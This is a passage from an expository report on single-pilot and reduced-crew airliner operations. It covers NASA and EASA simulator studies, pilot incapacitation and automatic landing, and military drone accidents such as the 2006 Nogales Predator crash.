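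The experiment also only failed to detect a difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The published measures are mostly pilots' answers and ratings, not how well they handled the flight. Battiste and colleagues nevertheless inferred that airlines could choose between hybrids and specialists on economic grounds. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that a pilot with good displays and a captain to talk to can join without having followed the flight and help with a decision that takes several minutes.

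### Two pilots, one resting, or one alone

In an early NASA study, pilots flew complete flights alone in a present-day cockpit. Johnson reports that their only errors were missed radio call signs. But the pilots thought they could not have managed in bad weather, at a complicated airport or with any malfunction.

Randall Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested how airline pilots handled malfunctions in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, and Werfelman's *Cutting Back?* (2018) describes the experiment in detail. Thirty-six pilots, in 18 crews, flew from Denver towards Albuquerque. Some runs had two pilots at work and some had one alone. In a third arrangement, called reduced-crew flying, one of the two rested during the cruise, wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the cockpit until his colleague called him back. The six failures included unreliable airspeed readings (as on Flight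 447), a fuel leak, and a rudder trim fault that took physical effort to counter. The experiment used no ground operator and no new technology.

| | Two pilots | Two pilots, one resting | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload during failures | Lower than for one pilot alone | Lower than for one pilot alone | Significantly higher |
| Use of checklists | Most consistent and accurate | Less consistent and accurate | Less consistent and accurate |
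| Pilots' rating of safety in normal flight | Completely acceptable, or nearly | Completely acceptable, or nearly | Unacceptable |
| Pilots' rating of safety during failures | Reduced but preserved | Generally unacceptable | Completely unacceptable, with a few exceptions |

Every flight ended in a safe landing, including those with one pilot. The pilots' low ratings are still reasonable, because a flight can land safely with little margin left. When the workload passed a certain point, pilots dropped tasks and then made mistakes or left steps out. They made errors in all three arrangements, with more in single-pilot than in reduced-crew flying, although the researchers had not finished analysing the errors when they published.

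A ground operator could provide some of the second pilot's help, such as knowing that Grand Junction, a little-used airport in Colorado, was nearby and suitable. The operator could also read checklists and talk to controllers, and some of the pilots thought such a "virtual co-pilot" would make single-pilot flying more acceptable. The report credited a two-pilot crew with "four hands, four eyes and two brains". An operator on the ground can supply the extra eyes and brain over a data link, but could not have helped to hold the rudder.

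One participant thought a pilot could rest without any problem if they could return within 90 seconds. The captain of Air France Flight 447 took about that long to return, and the aircraft was already deep in a stall when he arrived.

Simulators are good at revealing where people get confused, but they are a poor way to measure how often an arrangement would fail. Brandt and colleagues planned 210 runs, which stopped after the approach checklist. Even if all of them had continued to a safe landing, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 70, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An airline regulator would want a far lower rate. Pilots in a simulator also know that nobody will be hurt, and they have not spent months at a desk waiting for their first emergency.

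The experiments also assumed a fast data link that airliners did not yet have. Matessa and colleagues put the latency of existing cockpit data links at 40 seconds and projected 0.3 seconds for single-pilot passenger flights some twenty years later. They warned that the text messages controllers sent to cockpits had no authentication, so a pilot could accept a forged instruction.

### When the only pilot collapses

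The captain was fit to fly in all of NASA's co-pilot experiments, and the agency dealt with a collapsed captain only in written scenarios. In one, a captain in cruise says she may have mild food poisoning, and her heart rate and blood pressure look normal. Half an hour later, a cockpit camera detects vomiting. She does not answer the ground operator or the chief steward, and the automation reports that she has not made the inputs it expected. The operator concludes that she can no longer fly, hands over their other flights and takes command.

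The steward now has to reach the captain but cannot open the locked cockpit door from outside. Today the second pilot can open it, but here the operator unlocks it remotely, then locks it again after the cabin crew carry the captain out.

SAFELAND, a European research project, worked out the transfer of authority more fully. In *Toward single pilot operations*, Martins, Lieb and colleagues assume a health monitor that can detect a pilot's collapse, though its reliability is a separate problem. When the monitor detects a collapse, the automation first disables the cockpit controls, so the pilot cannot move them by accident, and keeps the aircraft on the route that controllers last approved. The operator watching the flight calls the pilot to rule out a false alarm. A pilot who is well can take the controls back.

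If nobody answers, the operator declares the pilot incapacitated and becomes the pilot in command, since the law requires a human in that position. In cruise, this operator is still watching other aircraft, so a colleague on standby studies the flight and then takes it over, which is the second transfer of command. Martins and colleagues acknowledge that handovers between ground stations are among the most critical moments in remote piloting, because a difference in settings can make an aircraft manoeuvre abruptly. In this case, there would be no pilot aboard able to correct a mistake.

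A system outside the pilot's control that can disable the cockpit is dangerous, because a faulty sensor or an intruder could trigger it. *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, a NASA paper on how much authority to pass to the ground, treats the data link and its supporting automation as safety-critical for similar reasons.

Air traffic controllers do much the same work as in any other emergency. The operator tells them that the pilot has collapsed, sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code 7700 and asks them to clear the airspace. The controllers give instructions to the operator, who relays them to the aircraft. SAFELAND's advisers disliked an alternative that gave controllers a larger role in controlling the flight.

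The two designs differ on where the aircraft should go after the captain collapses. Martins and colleagues want it on the ground as soon as possible. Matessa and colleagues also generally assume that a collapse is a declared emergency, but in both of their scenarios with a working data link, the ground pilot doesn't declare one and continues to the original destination. In their version for a long flight with a second pilot aboard, the aircraft diverts to the nearest suitable airport with medical facilities. A flight with no working pilot aboard seems at least as urgent, since the captain may need a hospital and a lost link would leave nobody in command.

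SAFELAND's automation lists airports with a long enough runway and suitable weather. The standby operator chooses one, agrees the route with controllers and uploads it, and the aircraft lands itself. The nearest airport may be unsuitable because automatic landing systems have wind and visibility limits, and the operator has no control stick for landing the aircraft manually.

In NASA's hardest scenario, the captain collapses and the link is lost. The automation detects both, sets the transponder to the codes for radio failure and emergency, informs the chief steward, chooses an airport and flies there. The dispatcher on the ground runs the same landing planner to work out where the aircraft is probably heading, and tells the controllers. The aircraft lands and stops on the runway. Johnson therefore lists the ability to land with neither pilot nor link among the requirements for the cockpit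 automation, though an aircraft with that ability can also land without a remote pilot when the link is working.

### Emergency automatic landing

Small aircraft already have a system of this kind, Autoland, made by the American aircraft electronics company Garmin and first approved by the FAA in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. Without anyone on the ground flying or commanding the aircraft, it picks an airport based on fuel, weather and runway length, broadcasts its planned actions to controllers in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

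Garmin reported the first complete use of its automatic landing system in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The aircraft's operator said the two pilots aboard had put on oxygen masks, were conscious throughout and chose to let the system finish. The landing is good evidence that the system works outside tests, but the system was not taking over from a lone pilot who had collapsed.

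If the pilot collapses in an otherwise sound aircraft, automatic landing has clear advantages over a remote pilot because it needs no handover, data link or person on standby. A remote pilot could still improve the outcome by talking to the cabin crew, choosing an airport close to a hospital or changing the plan when a controller asks. A remote pilot would matter most if the aircraft was also damaged in a way its designers had not foreseen. Matessa and colleagues expect that an operator in sole command of such a flight might need help from other ground operators, but NASA's experiments with ground co-pilots did not test that situation.

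## Europe's study of one pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of two pilots sleep during the cruise, much as in the reduced-crew flights that Bailey and colleagues simulated. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *extended minimum-crew operations*. Both pilots would stay aboard, whereas NASA put the second pilot on the ground. Long-haul airliners often carry three or four pilots so that they can rest in turn, and the manufacturers want to reduce that number.

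The sleeping pilot would have the same central task as an incident manager, which is to come back after a time away, find out what has happened and help. The sleeper is unusually well placed to do this, as a qualified pilot who knows the flight, needs no data link and is at most a short walk from the controls. A supervisor in a control centre would also be qualified and should already be awake, but would have none of the other advantages.

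EASA commissioned a study of flying with one pilot in the cockpit from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, with DLR, its German counterpart. In June 2025, Zon and Roelen (2025) brought the results together in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They drew on literature reviews, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. They then worked through the events that can disrupt cruise flight, from a sick passenger to an engine failure, and asked whether one pilot could handle each as safely as two.

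Pilots already fly alone for short periods while a colleague naps. European guidance lets a tired pilot nap in the cockpit seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Hilditch (2020) tracked 44 pilots at one long-haul airline and found such naps on 46 per cent of 239 flights. The manufacturers are considering having one pilot fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes, roughly three times as long. Airlines would also plan these periods in advance, whereas pilots now nap to deal with unexpected tiredness.

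### Waking up to an engine fire

*Sleep inertia* is grogginess and poor thinking after waking. It can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research reviewed in EASA's *Duration of Sleep Inertia*. It probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly, and it varies between people in ways nobody can yet predict.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tried to measure how sleep inertia affects a crew. They wanted ten crews to fly an Airbus A320 simulator twice, once with an interrupted rest and once without. Recruitment was difficult, and only five crews took part, each flying once. The ten pilots, all men, arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. At half past six, during a simulated flight from Munich to Cape Verde, each first officer put on a sleeping mask and earplugs and rested in his cockpit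 seat while the captain flew alone. Electrodes on the first officer's face recorded his sleep.

For three of the crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake his colleague. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours, including 20 minutes at the end for the sleeping pilot to wake up, and had the same engine fire 40 minutes later.

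| Average time from the start of the fire | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the engine's fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Clearing the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The interrupted crews were about as quick with the urgent actions. They took longer to clear the warning, largely because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step time-critical. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act. His captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. This worked but took more effort.

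The experiment showed no effect of sleep inertia on how fast crews fought the fire, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because five crews are too few for any statistical test. The conditions were also fairly easy. Two of the three woken pilots had slept for only 38 minutes on average, woke from the lightest stage of sleep and had been awake for almost four minutes when the fire started. The electrodes failed on the third. A pilot woken from deep sleep by the fire alarm itself would probably do worse. Airline pilots also know the engine fire drill well, and the researchers timed that drill but did not score the harder decision about where to land.

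The pilot who stayed awake may be a bigger worry than the one who rested. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while they were alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. The two captains who flew the whole period averaged 8.5 on a nine-point sleepiness scale after an hour and a half alone. Some pilots avoided shifting in their seats or calling the cabin for fear of waking their colleague. When the airport closed, the captains quickly recognised that the rules required them to end the rest period, but they were slow to do so.

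The early start and a ban on coffee and food in the simulator must have made the captains sleepier. But long-haul crews do fly through the night, and there is little other research to compare with these results. Marsman, Karwal and Simons (2024), in *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*, reviewed the literature for the project and found a lack of evidence on how long periods alone in a cockpit affect pilots.

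### Getting back into the flight

The second experiment tested a resting pilot's return to the cockpit, using pilots who had not slept. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 training simulator in Munich in September 2024. This time the more senior pilot rested, in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, while a colleague flew. When called, he was back in his seat within four minutes. To simulate sleep inertia, he was not allowed to touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

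In one emergency, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the most likely place to land, worsened until the airport closed. Five of the nine returning pilots broke the 15-minute rule. One of them started work about 90 seconds after sitting down, twelve minutes too early.

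Several participants reasonably called a fixed waiting time artificial, and thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to sit idle while a colleague struggled. But letting pilots decide for themselves when they are fit is no better supported, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and may overestimate what they can do. Zon and Roelen want clear guidelines on which actions and decisions a newly woken pilot can safely handle, but the research needed to write them is missing.

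Even a fully awake pilot needs to catch up after returning to the cockpit. In the medical emergency, three of the nine crews never completed the briefing meant to bring the returning pilot up to date. One returning pilot first chose Lisbon because he had missed an official notice about the airport. In another crew, the pilot flying alone had chosen Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and the two pilots corrected the mistake only once they were back together.

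The crews in the A320 experiment also said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. They blamed both the sleeper's grogginess and the time he had spent not following the flight. But they had no set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so a good one might help. Zon and Roelen suggest that the aircraft should display a summary of what changed during the rest, which the pilot could read while still waking up.

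Flying alone was not especially demanding at first. In the medical emergency, the lone pilots' median rating of mental demand was 3 out of 10. Those who called their colleague early found it easier than those who waited, and six of the nine waited until they were sure they would have to divert. In the other emergency, one hydraulic system overheated and then a second one leaked, with the leak timed to begin as the resting pilot returned. Workload varied widely between crews and was high for some lone pilots. The participants thought that no one could have completed the recovery alone without a working autopilot.

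Niedermeier and Buch did not test the same emergencies with two pilots at the controls throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether these crews misread airport notices more often than ordinary crews, who also misread them. The researchers describe their aim as finding hazards, which nine crews can do, and make no claim about how often the hazards would occur.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves no time for briefings or waiting periods. At 35,000 feet, people on board can act sensibly for about 15 to 30 seconds afterwards. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Zon and Roelen could not say whether this is feasible. They assume the aircraft would start an emergency descent by itself, so the passengers' safety would not depend on how quickly either pilot reacted.

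### Noticing that a pilot has collapsed

If the pilot flying falls ill while the other is asleep, somebody or something has to wake the sleeping pilot. At present, the colleague in the next seat would notice the illness. The project's benchmark is a 1971 simulator study in which pilots faked a subtle incapacitation. Their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. A machine that replaced the colleague would have to be about as fast and recognise confusion and drowsiness as well as unconsciousness.

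The rate of pilot incapacitation depends heavily on what is counted. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite an American rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per ten million flight hours. Zon and Roelen put the probability of a sudden and complete collapse at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, but give no unit, so the two figures cannot be compared. The project's survey drew 6,300 respondents, of whom 4,161 described incapacitation or impairment. They reported noticing a subtle case in a colleague about twice in every thousand flight hours. Even if the true rate of medical incapacitation were ten times the American figure, subtle cases would still be thousands of times more common.

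The survey figure is uncertain. The questionnaire did not define "subtle", and many respondents described exhaustion, including pilots who had fallen asleep at the controls. Pilots with an incident to report may also have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, the survey could not count cases that colleagues failed to notice. Tiredness is still the form of impairment that matters most for the manufacturers' proposal, since the pilot flying would spend two hours or more alone with little to do.

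None of the available detectors can yet match a colleague, who can see sweat or a change in skin colour and ask whether the pilot is well. Cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may confuse them. Sensors on the body would work better for some conditions, but pilots are unlikely to accept them, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot in cruise may make no inputs for long stretches. A button that the pilot must press at intervals, like the vigilance device in a train cab, avoids this problem but may cause false alarms and interrupt the pilot.

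Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes. They would notice a pilot who had passed out, though perhaps 15 minutes late, and might well miss one who was only confused. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

The pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet on average every two hours or slightly more. A pilot who cannot wait until the sleeping pilot has fully woken must leave the aircraft to someone with sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen treat the absent pilot in that case as incapacitated.

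Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that American charter and similar flights in the 1980s had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation, with 32 deaths, all of them on aircraft with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases over the same decade, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The figures come from accident data, which would tend to include a lone pilot's illness mainly when it ended badly. The single-pilot aircraft also lacked the kind of automatic landing system described in the last section. Still, the 51 recoveries are strong evidence for the value of having a second pilot who is awake.

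### Checking one's own work

Pilots in a two-person crew constantly check each other. One sets a new altitude and the other confirms it, or one proposes an airport and the other looks for reasons against it. This *cross-checking* catches slips, forgotten steps and bad decisions, but it would stop whenever one pilot went to rest.

Software can take over part of it, such as comparing a selected altitude with the one that air traffic control sent. It is much harder to automate a check on whether Seville is a better choice than Faro for a sick passenger in bad weather, and Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural solution that covers all such decisions. Pilots can review their own work, but someone who has misunderstood a situation will probably misunderstand it again. The pilot who chose Lisbon is an example, although one case is not enough to tell how common the problem would be.

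This is the study's most directly relevant finding for a control centre, because it does not depend on sleep. Like a lone pilot, a single supervisor of four aircraft would have no one to question a decision, unless the centre paid a second person to do so.

### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that safety equal to that of today's two-pilot flights "can currently not be demonstrated" for the proposal. The wording on EASA's project page is slightly narrower. It uses the current cockpit as the reference and applies the conclusion only within the limits of the research.

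In aviation, whoever wants to change a rule has to show that flights will stay as safe, so a proposal can fail for lack of evidence without being found dangerous. Much of the evidence for this proposal was missing. The manufacturers told the researchers that new aircraft would monitor their pilots and support the briefings, but gave no details of how, so no one could assess these systems. The experiments were small, and in the A320 all five crews put out their fire. The strongest arguments against the proposal are that the detectors do not yet work well enough and that nobody knows how to replace some of the checks. Both are judgements about present technology and could change.

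The study also did not settle the main argument for the proposal, that sleep during the cruise might make pilots fresher for the landing. The two A320 pilots who had the full rest slept for 99 of the 130 minutes available. Afterwards, one was clearly less tired than his captain and the other was just as tired.

### Airbus, the pilots and the regulators

Airbus presented the idea in December 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck write that its design aims include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping the pilot with system failures, limiting errors and allowing a safe toilet break. The study found the proposal inadequate on largely the same problems. Airbus and the researchers seem to agree about what needs solving, but it is still unclear whether anyone can solve it.

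Zon and Roelen expect no economic benefit, because they assume that regulators will keep the current limits on pilots' working hours. Airlines would save money only if the rules let two-pilot crews work longer duties because they had slept during the flight, and the researchers found no sign that such a change was coming.

Pilots' unions oppose the proposal and want at least two pilots at the controls throughout a flight. ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, made its case in a 2019 white paper, *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. The European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA sat on the project's consultation group, alongside Airbus, Embraer, Dassault and the airlines' association IATA. Pilots who answered the project's survey worried about loneliness, boredom and fatigue in cruise, and about an unmanageable workload for one person during take-off,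 landing and emergencies. Unions have an interest in how many pilots airlines employ, but the study supports several of their safety arguments.

The dispute limited how openly the researchers could communicate. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes the topic as very sensitive. EASA asked the project to stop updating its own website so that there would be one official source, and decided that the researchers should not speak at public events. In response to growing criticism, the researchers drafted answers to nine common questions, but in June 2025 they were still waiting for EASA to approve them.

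EASA has since turned its rulemaking towards what it calls a "smart cockpit", which would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and detect incapacitation. Airlines would first use it with two pilots aboard, and EASA will consider smaller crews only if the technologies prove their value on those flights. Having two pilots aboard lets engineers compare a detector's readings with what the other pilot notices, but they cannot learn from these flights how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

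Flying an airliner with one pilot from take-off to landing is further off. Europe already certifies some small jets for a single pilot if specified equipment, such as an autopilot, is installed and working. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people are aboard, so this practice cannot simply be extended to airliners.

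In September 2026, the US FAA withdrew exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The FAA had compared the accident records of two groups of aircraft that both flew with one pilot. The comparison may show that one group had a worse record, but it does not measure how much a second pilot would have helped either group.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude, as Johnson did, that a large airliner with one pilot would have to be able to land by itself. Near the ground, they add, even a short delay in noticing that the pilot had collapsed could be fatal. The pilot would then mostly monitor, and would be there to make decisions when something unforeseen happened, which is close to an incident manager's job done from inside the aircraft. They considered moving part of that job to a ground operator, but found that researchers do not yet understand well enough,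 for either role, how people perform when long boredom gives way to a sudden rush of work.

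## Military drones and the 2006 Nogales crash

Crews on the ground have flown large military drones since the 1990s, and have dealt with equipment faults and long night shifts. A drone pilot has more direct control than an incident manager would, and the drone carries no one who could die in a crash. But like an incident manager, the pilot has to understand a distant aircraft from a screen, and often has to take it over from someone else in mid-flight.

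### How a crew flies a Predator

The Predator is a propeller aircraft built by the American company General Atomics. The US Air Force calls the original version the MQ-1 and the larger Predator B the MQ-9 or Reaper. The Predator B has a wingspan of 20 metres and can fly for more than 30 hours. A pilot and a camera operator sit at neighbouring consoles in a ground control station, and for much of the flight the autopilot holds the height, speed and heading the pilot has chosen.

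Two crews share each flight on overseas missions. Airmen near the war zone handle take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The local crew uses a direct radio link, which works only while the aircraft is above the horizon. The distant crew uses a satellite link, which reaches much further but adds latency.

A nearby crew lands the aircraft because signal delay can make landing from a distance dangerous. If the picture takes one second to reach the pilot and the pilot's command takes another second to get back, an aircraft flying at 220 knots, which a Predator B can exceed, travels 226 metres before it starts to respond to what the pilot saw. On a normal landing approach at 105 knots, it travels 108 metres in those two seconds and sinks nearly six, which is enough to turn a good landing into a crash. A pilot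 who makes a second correction before seeing the effect of the first can also set the aircraft swinging.

### From a frozen screen to the crash

The Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, and General Atomics supplied the pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the most detailed account. The pilot was using a direct radio link from an army airfield in Arizona, so satellite delay played no part.

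The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position shut it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle position, which locked the iris.

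Before take-off, the first console twice failed to connect to the aircraft. On the manufacturer's advice, a technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles. Both then connected, and the aircraft left almost two hours late, at 6:51 p.m. The pilots took turns flying, and the one involved in the accident began his second turn at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards his lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data.

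The pilot decided to fly from the second console. The agent left the station, and at 3:32:57 the pilot transferred control without matching the levers. The second console's lever was still in the middle, so the transfer cut off the engine's fuel. An engine-failure warning appeared four seconds later, but the pilot saw the aircraft losing height and did not know why. The technician remembered him saying that this console had frozen as well.

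The two men then cut the radio link on purpose by switching off the station's transmitter. This should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route until they could reconnect. Cutting the link would have been sensible if both consoles had frozen, but the second one was working. With no engine power, the aircraft glided down until hills and the horizon blocked the radio signal. It had switched off its back-up satellite link to save its battery.

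The pilot had telephoned his instructor, who was in a hangar nearby. The instructor arrived shortly after the transmitter shut off, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then nobody could re-establish contact with the aircraft. At about 3:50, roughly 17 minutes after the transfer, it hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

### The missed diagnosis

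In *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, the NTSB explained why the pilot missed the engine failure. The second console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. A lower display showed the warning, but among several others in no order of priority. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought they had lost the satellite link. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

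Like the crew of Flight 447, the Nogales crew noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, so they gave up the link they needed to fix the fault. The instructor saw the mistake almost at once, which supports Zon and Roelen's concern that a lone pilot has nobody to check their decisions.

Air traffic controllers could not help much either. The aircraft's transponder, which reports its identity and height, had also shut down to save power. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, controllers lost the height reading at about 3:33 and the last radar trace at about 3:39. The pilot told them he had lost the link, but not that the aircraft had left its protected airspace. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency. The controllers' supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news that the drone had landed by itself, as he believed it had on earlier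 occasions. The controllers did not know where it was for nearly three hours. Their centre's manager later said he had not thought the crash counted as an accident, because nobody had boarded the aircraft.

### Design, procedure and training

The NTSB's formal statement of cause begins with the pilot's failure to use the checklist and also cites the absence of an instructor from the station. But its first recommendation, in *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), was that the agency have General Atomics change the design so that a crew cannot shut down the engine by accident.

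The design fault was that one lever had two unrelated functions and control could pass between consoles whose levers were set differently. It had already caused trouble in July 2004, when a US Coast Guard crew switched positions on a very similar aircraft and cut off its fuel. They restarted the engine. After Nogales, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers were set differently, but the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge the change when it wrote to the agency.

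The procedures were better than the design, but nobody followed them. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before a transfer and required a pilot in each seat. The agency's rules had the technician act as co-pilot during a transfer. The pilot said he was in a hurry. Maintenance was also lax. One log recorded 16 frozen screens since December 2005, and staff had come to treat them as routine and restarted the equipment without finding the cause. Swapping the processor cards before take-off may only have moved the fault from one console to the other.

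The pilot had 519 hours on the original Predator, whose console has no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. Five of those 27 hours were training, all in the real aircraft because no simulator was available. He had not completed the modules on handing over control, either on the ground or in the air, and his records showed no training in switching consoles. The agency had allowed him to fly only if an instructor was in the room.

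The block on mismatched levers would have been the most dependable remedy, since it would have worked even for a hurried, poorly trained pilot. It would not have fixed the poor warnings, though, and the next engine failure might have had a different cause. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* describes one such failure, which happened just over three months later. A civilian pilot in Nevada tried to raise a Predator's landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and turned off the engine.

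### What a drone does after a lost link

A Predator B that loses contact normally turns to a preset heading and, unless it is already high enough, climbs at full power for 51 seconds. It then flies to a point 2.5 nautical miles away. Once it reaches that point at the set height, or after 30 minutes, it follows a stored series of positions and heights. In 2006 it could not land by itself, so if no crew regained contact, it kept flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

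The people who planned the lost-link routes had not taken enough care over where an aircraft might crash. A contractor chose the positions from an internet satellite map with images up to three years old, and neither the contractor nor the agency checked in any other way whether people lived below them. Pilots could also change the plan in flight, but did not always understand the effects. On the night of the crash, an earlier pilot had set the lost-link height at 9,000 feet and not raised it when the aircraft moved to a new area, so the aircraft could have descended out of its reserved airspace even with a working engine. The NTSB asked for routes that ended in a safe place to crash.

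A stored plan must also suit the stage of the flight. In 2017, an MQ-9 Reaper lost its link soon after the distant crew had handed it to the local landing crew, because of interference from another Reaper's transmitter on the ground. The landing crew's emergency route had not reached the aircraft, so it followed the distant crew's longer route, which it did not have enough fuel to finish. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after losing the link.

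A link that comes back at the wrong moment can also do harm. In 2015, an MQ-1 lost contact during its take-off run, then briefly regained it and received the pilot's right-rudder command. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the command swung the aircraft across the runway and made a successful automatic take-off very unlikely.

An aircraft can also follow the wrong plan because its link is still connected. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank describes a Global Hawk, a large jet-powered drone, whose ground workstation froze after 14 hours of flight in August 2021. If the pilot had cut the link, the drone would have descended and landed by itself. The pilot left the useless link connected, so the drone arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed near its base in North Dakota. At Nogales, by contrast, the crew cut a link that was still working. In both cases, people had to decide whether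 the aircraft would be safer without them, and they had little information because their console had frozen.

### Handovers, boredom and missing cues

The lever at Nogales was in the wrong position because the state of the controls was not passed on from one desk to another. The pilot had also taken over from a colleague about half an hour earlier, but he said the briefing was normal and that nothing about the flight had changed.

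A crew taking over a drone can misread its settings even when they are correct. In June 2016, a crew in Nevada had just received an MQ-9 from the launch crew when the aircraft began climbing to an altitude stored in its autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the new pilot mistook the climb for a malfunction. To switch off the autopilot, he selected the landing configuration, which also turned off the stall protection. The aircraft stalled moments later, and he missed the warnings because he was busy with the handover checklist.

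Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that a remote pilot may hand over to someone on another continent and then go home, whereas a resting airline pilot is still aboard. Hobbs also thinks ground stations are more open to interruption than cockpits, since managers can walk in and offer opinions. He suggests banning unnecessary conversation during handovers, as airlines do at low altitude.

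Remote pilots also lack the physical cues that a pilot aboard would have. Mitchell Bannink, who flies airliners and heads a university's drone pilots, points out that nobody on the ground can hear the rush of air when an aircraft dives. He says automation has to make up for this, so crews rely on it even more. At Nogales, a pilot aboard would probably have heard and felt the engine stop.

Hobbs also worries about the jump from hours of monotony to an emergency, and wonders whether comfortable chairs and dim lighting make it worse. Missy Cummings, who studied drone operators in their trailers as a doctoral student, found that quiet periods made them bored and less alert. Research on vigilance makes both plausible, but boredom does not explain the Nogales crash. The pilot noticed the frozen screen and acted quickly, and the NTSB did not list fatigue or inattention as a cause.

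### Accident rates over time

Drones used to crash far more often than other military aircraft. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), an FAA study, described their accident rate as generally much higher than that of aircraft with pilots aboard. In a 2026 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Cummings put it at 16 times the rate for fighter jets. According to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), the article draws on the military's mistakes in the early days of drones. Her figure can hold only for that period or for particular kinds of operation.

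By about 2011, the Air Force's large drones had 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. The article quotes an Air Force analyst who said this was below the rate for the F-16 fighter. The claim of sixteen times the F-16's rate therefore cannot describe these drones at that time, because it would mean more than 60 accidents per 100,000 hours. The magazine put the rate for the MQ-1 alone at about 6.6 at another point, and falling.

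Measuring crashes per flight hour favours drones over fighters, because a drone may fly for 14 hours between take-off and landing, while a fighter usually lands much sooner. Crash rates also vary by type of drone. Army safety officials reported in June 2013 that the Army's drones, many of them smaller than the Predator, had crashed at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft over the previous nine months.

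More recent public figures are mostly accident counts rather than rates. The MQ-9 fleet averaged 7.2 serious accidents a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). That figure can't be used to tell whether the aircraft became safer without the hours flown.

### Human error and automatic landing

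Estimates of the share of drone accidents caused by people vary widely. Early military research cited by DRONELIFE (2026) found human factors in 60.2 per cent of 221 cases. Robert Herz, an Air Force officer who studied Predator accidents for a doctorate, attributed 71 per cent of those from 2003 to 2006 to human error, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Predator accidents blamed on crew error*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist working with the Air Force, found that equipment had been the main problem from 1997 to 2006 but blamed people for 83 per cent of more recent accidents.

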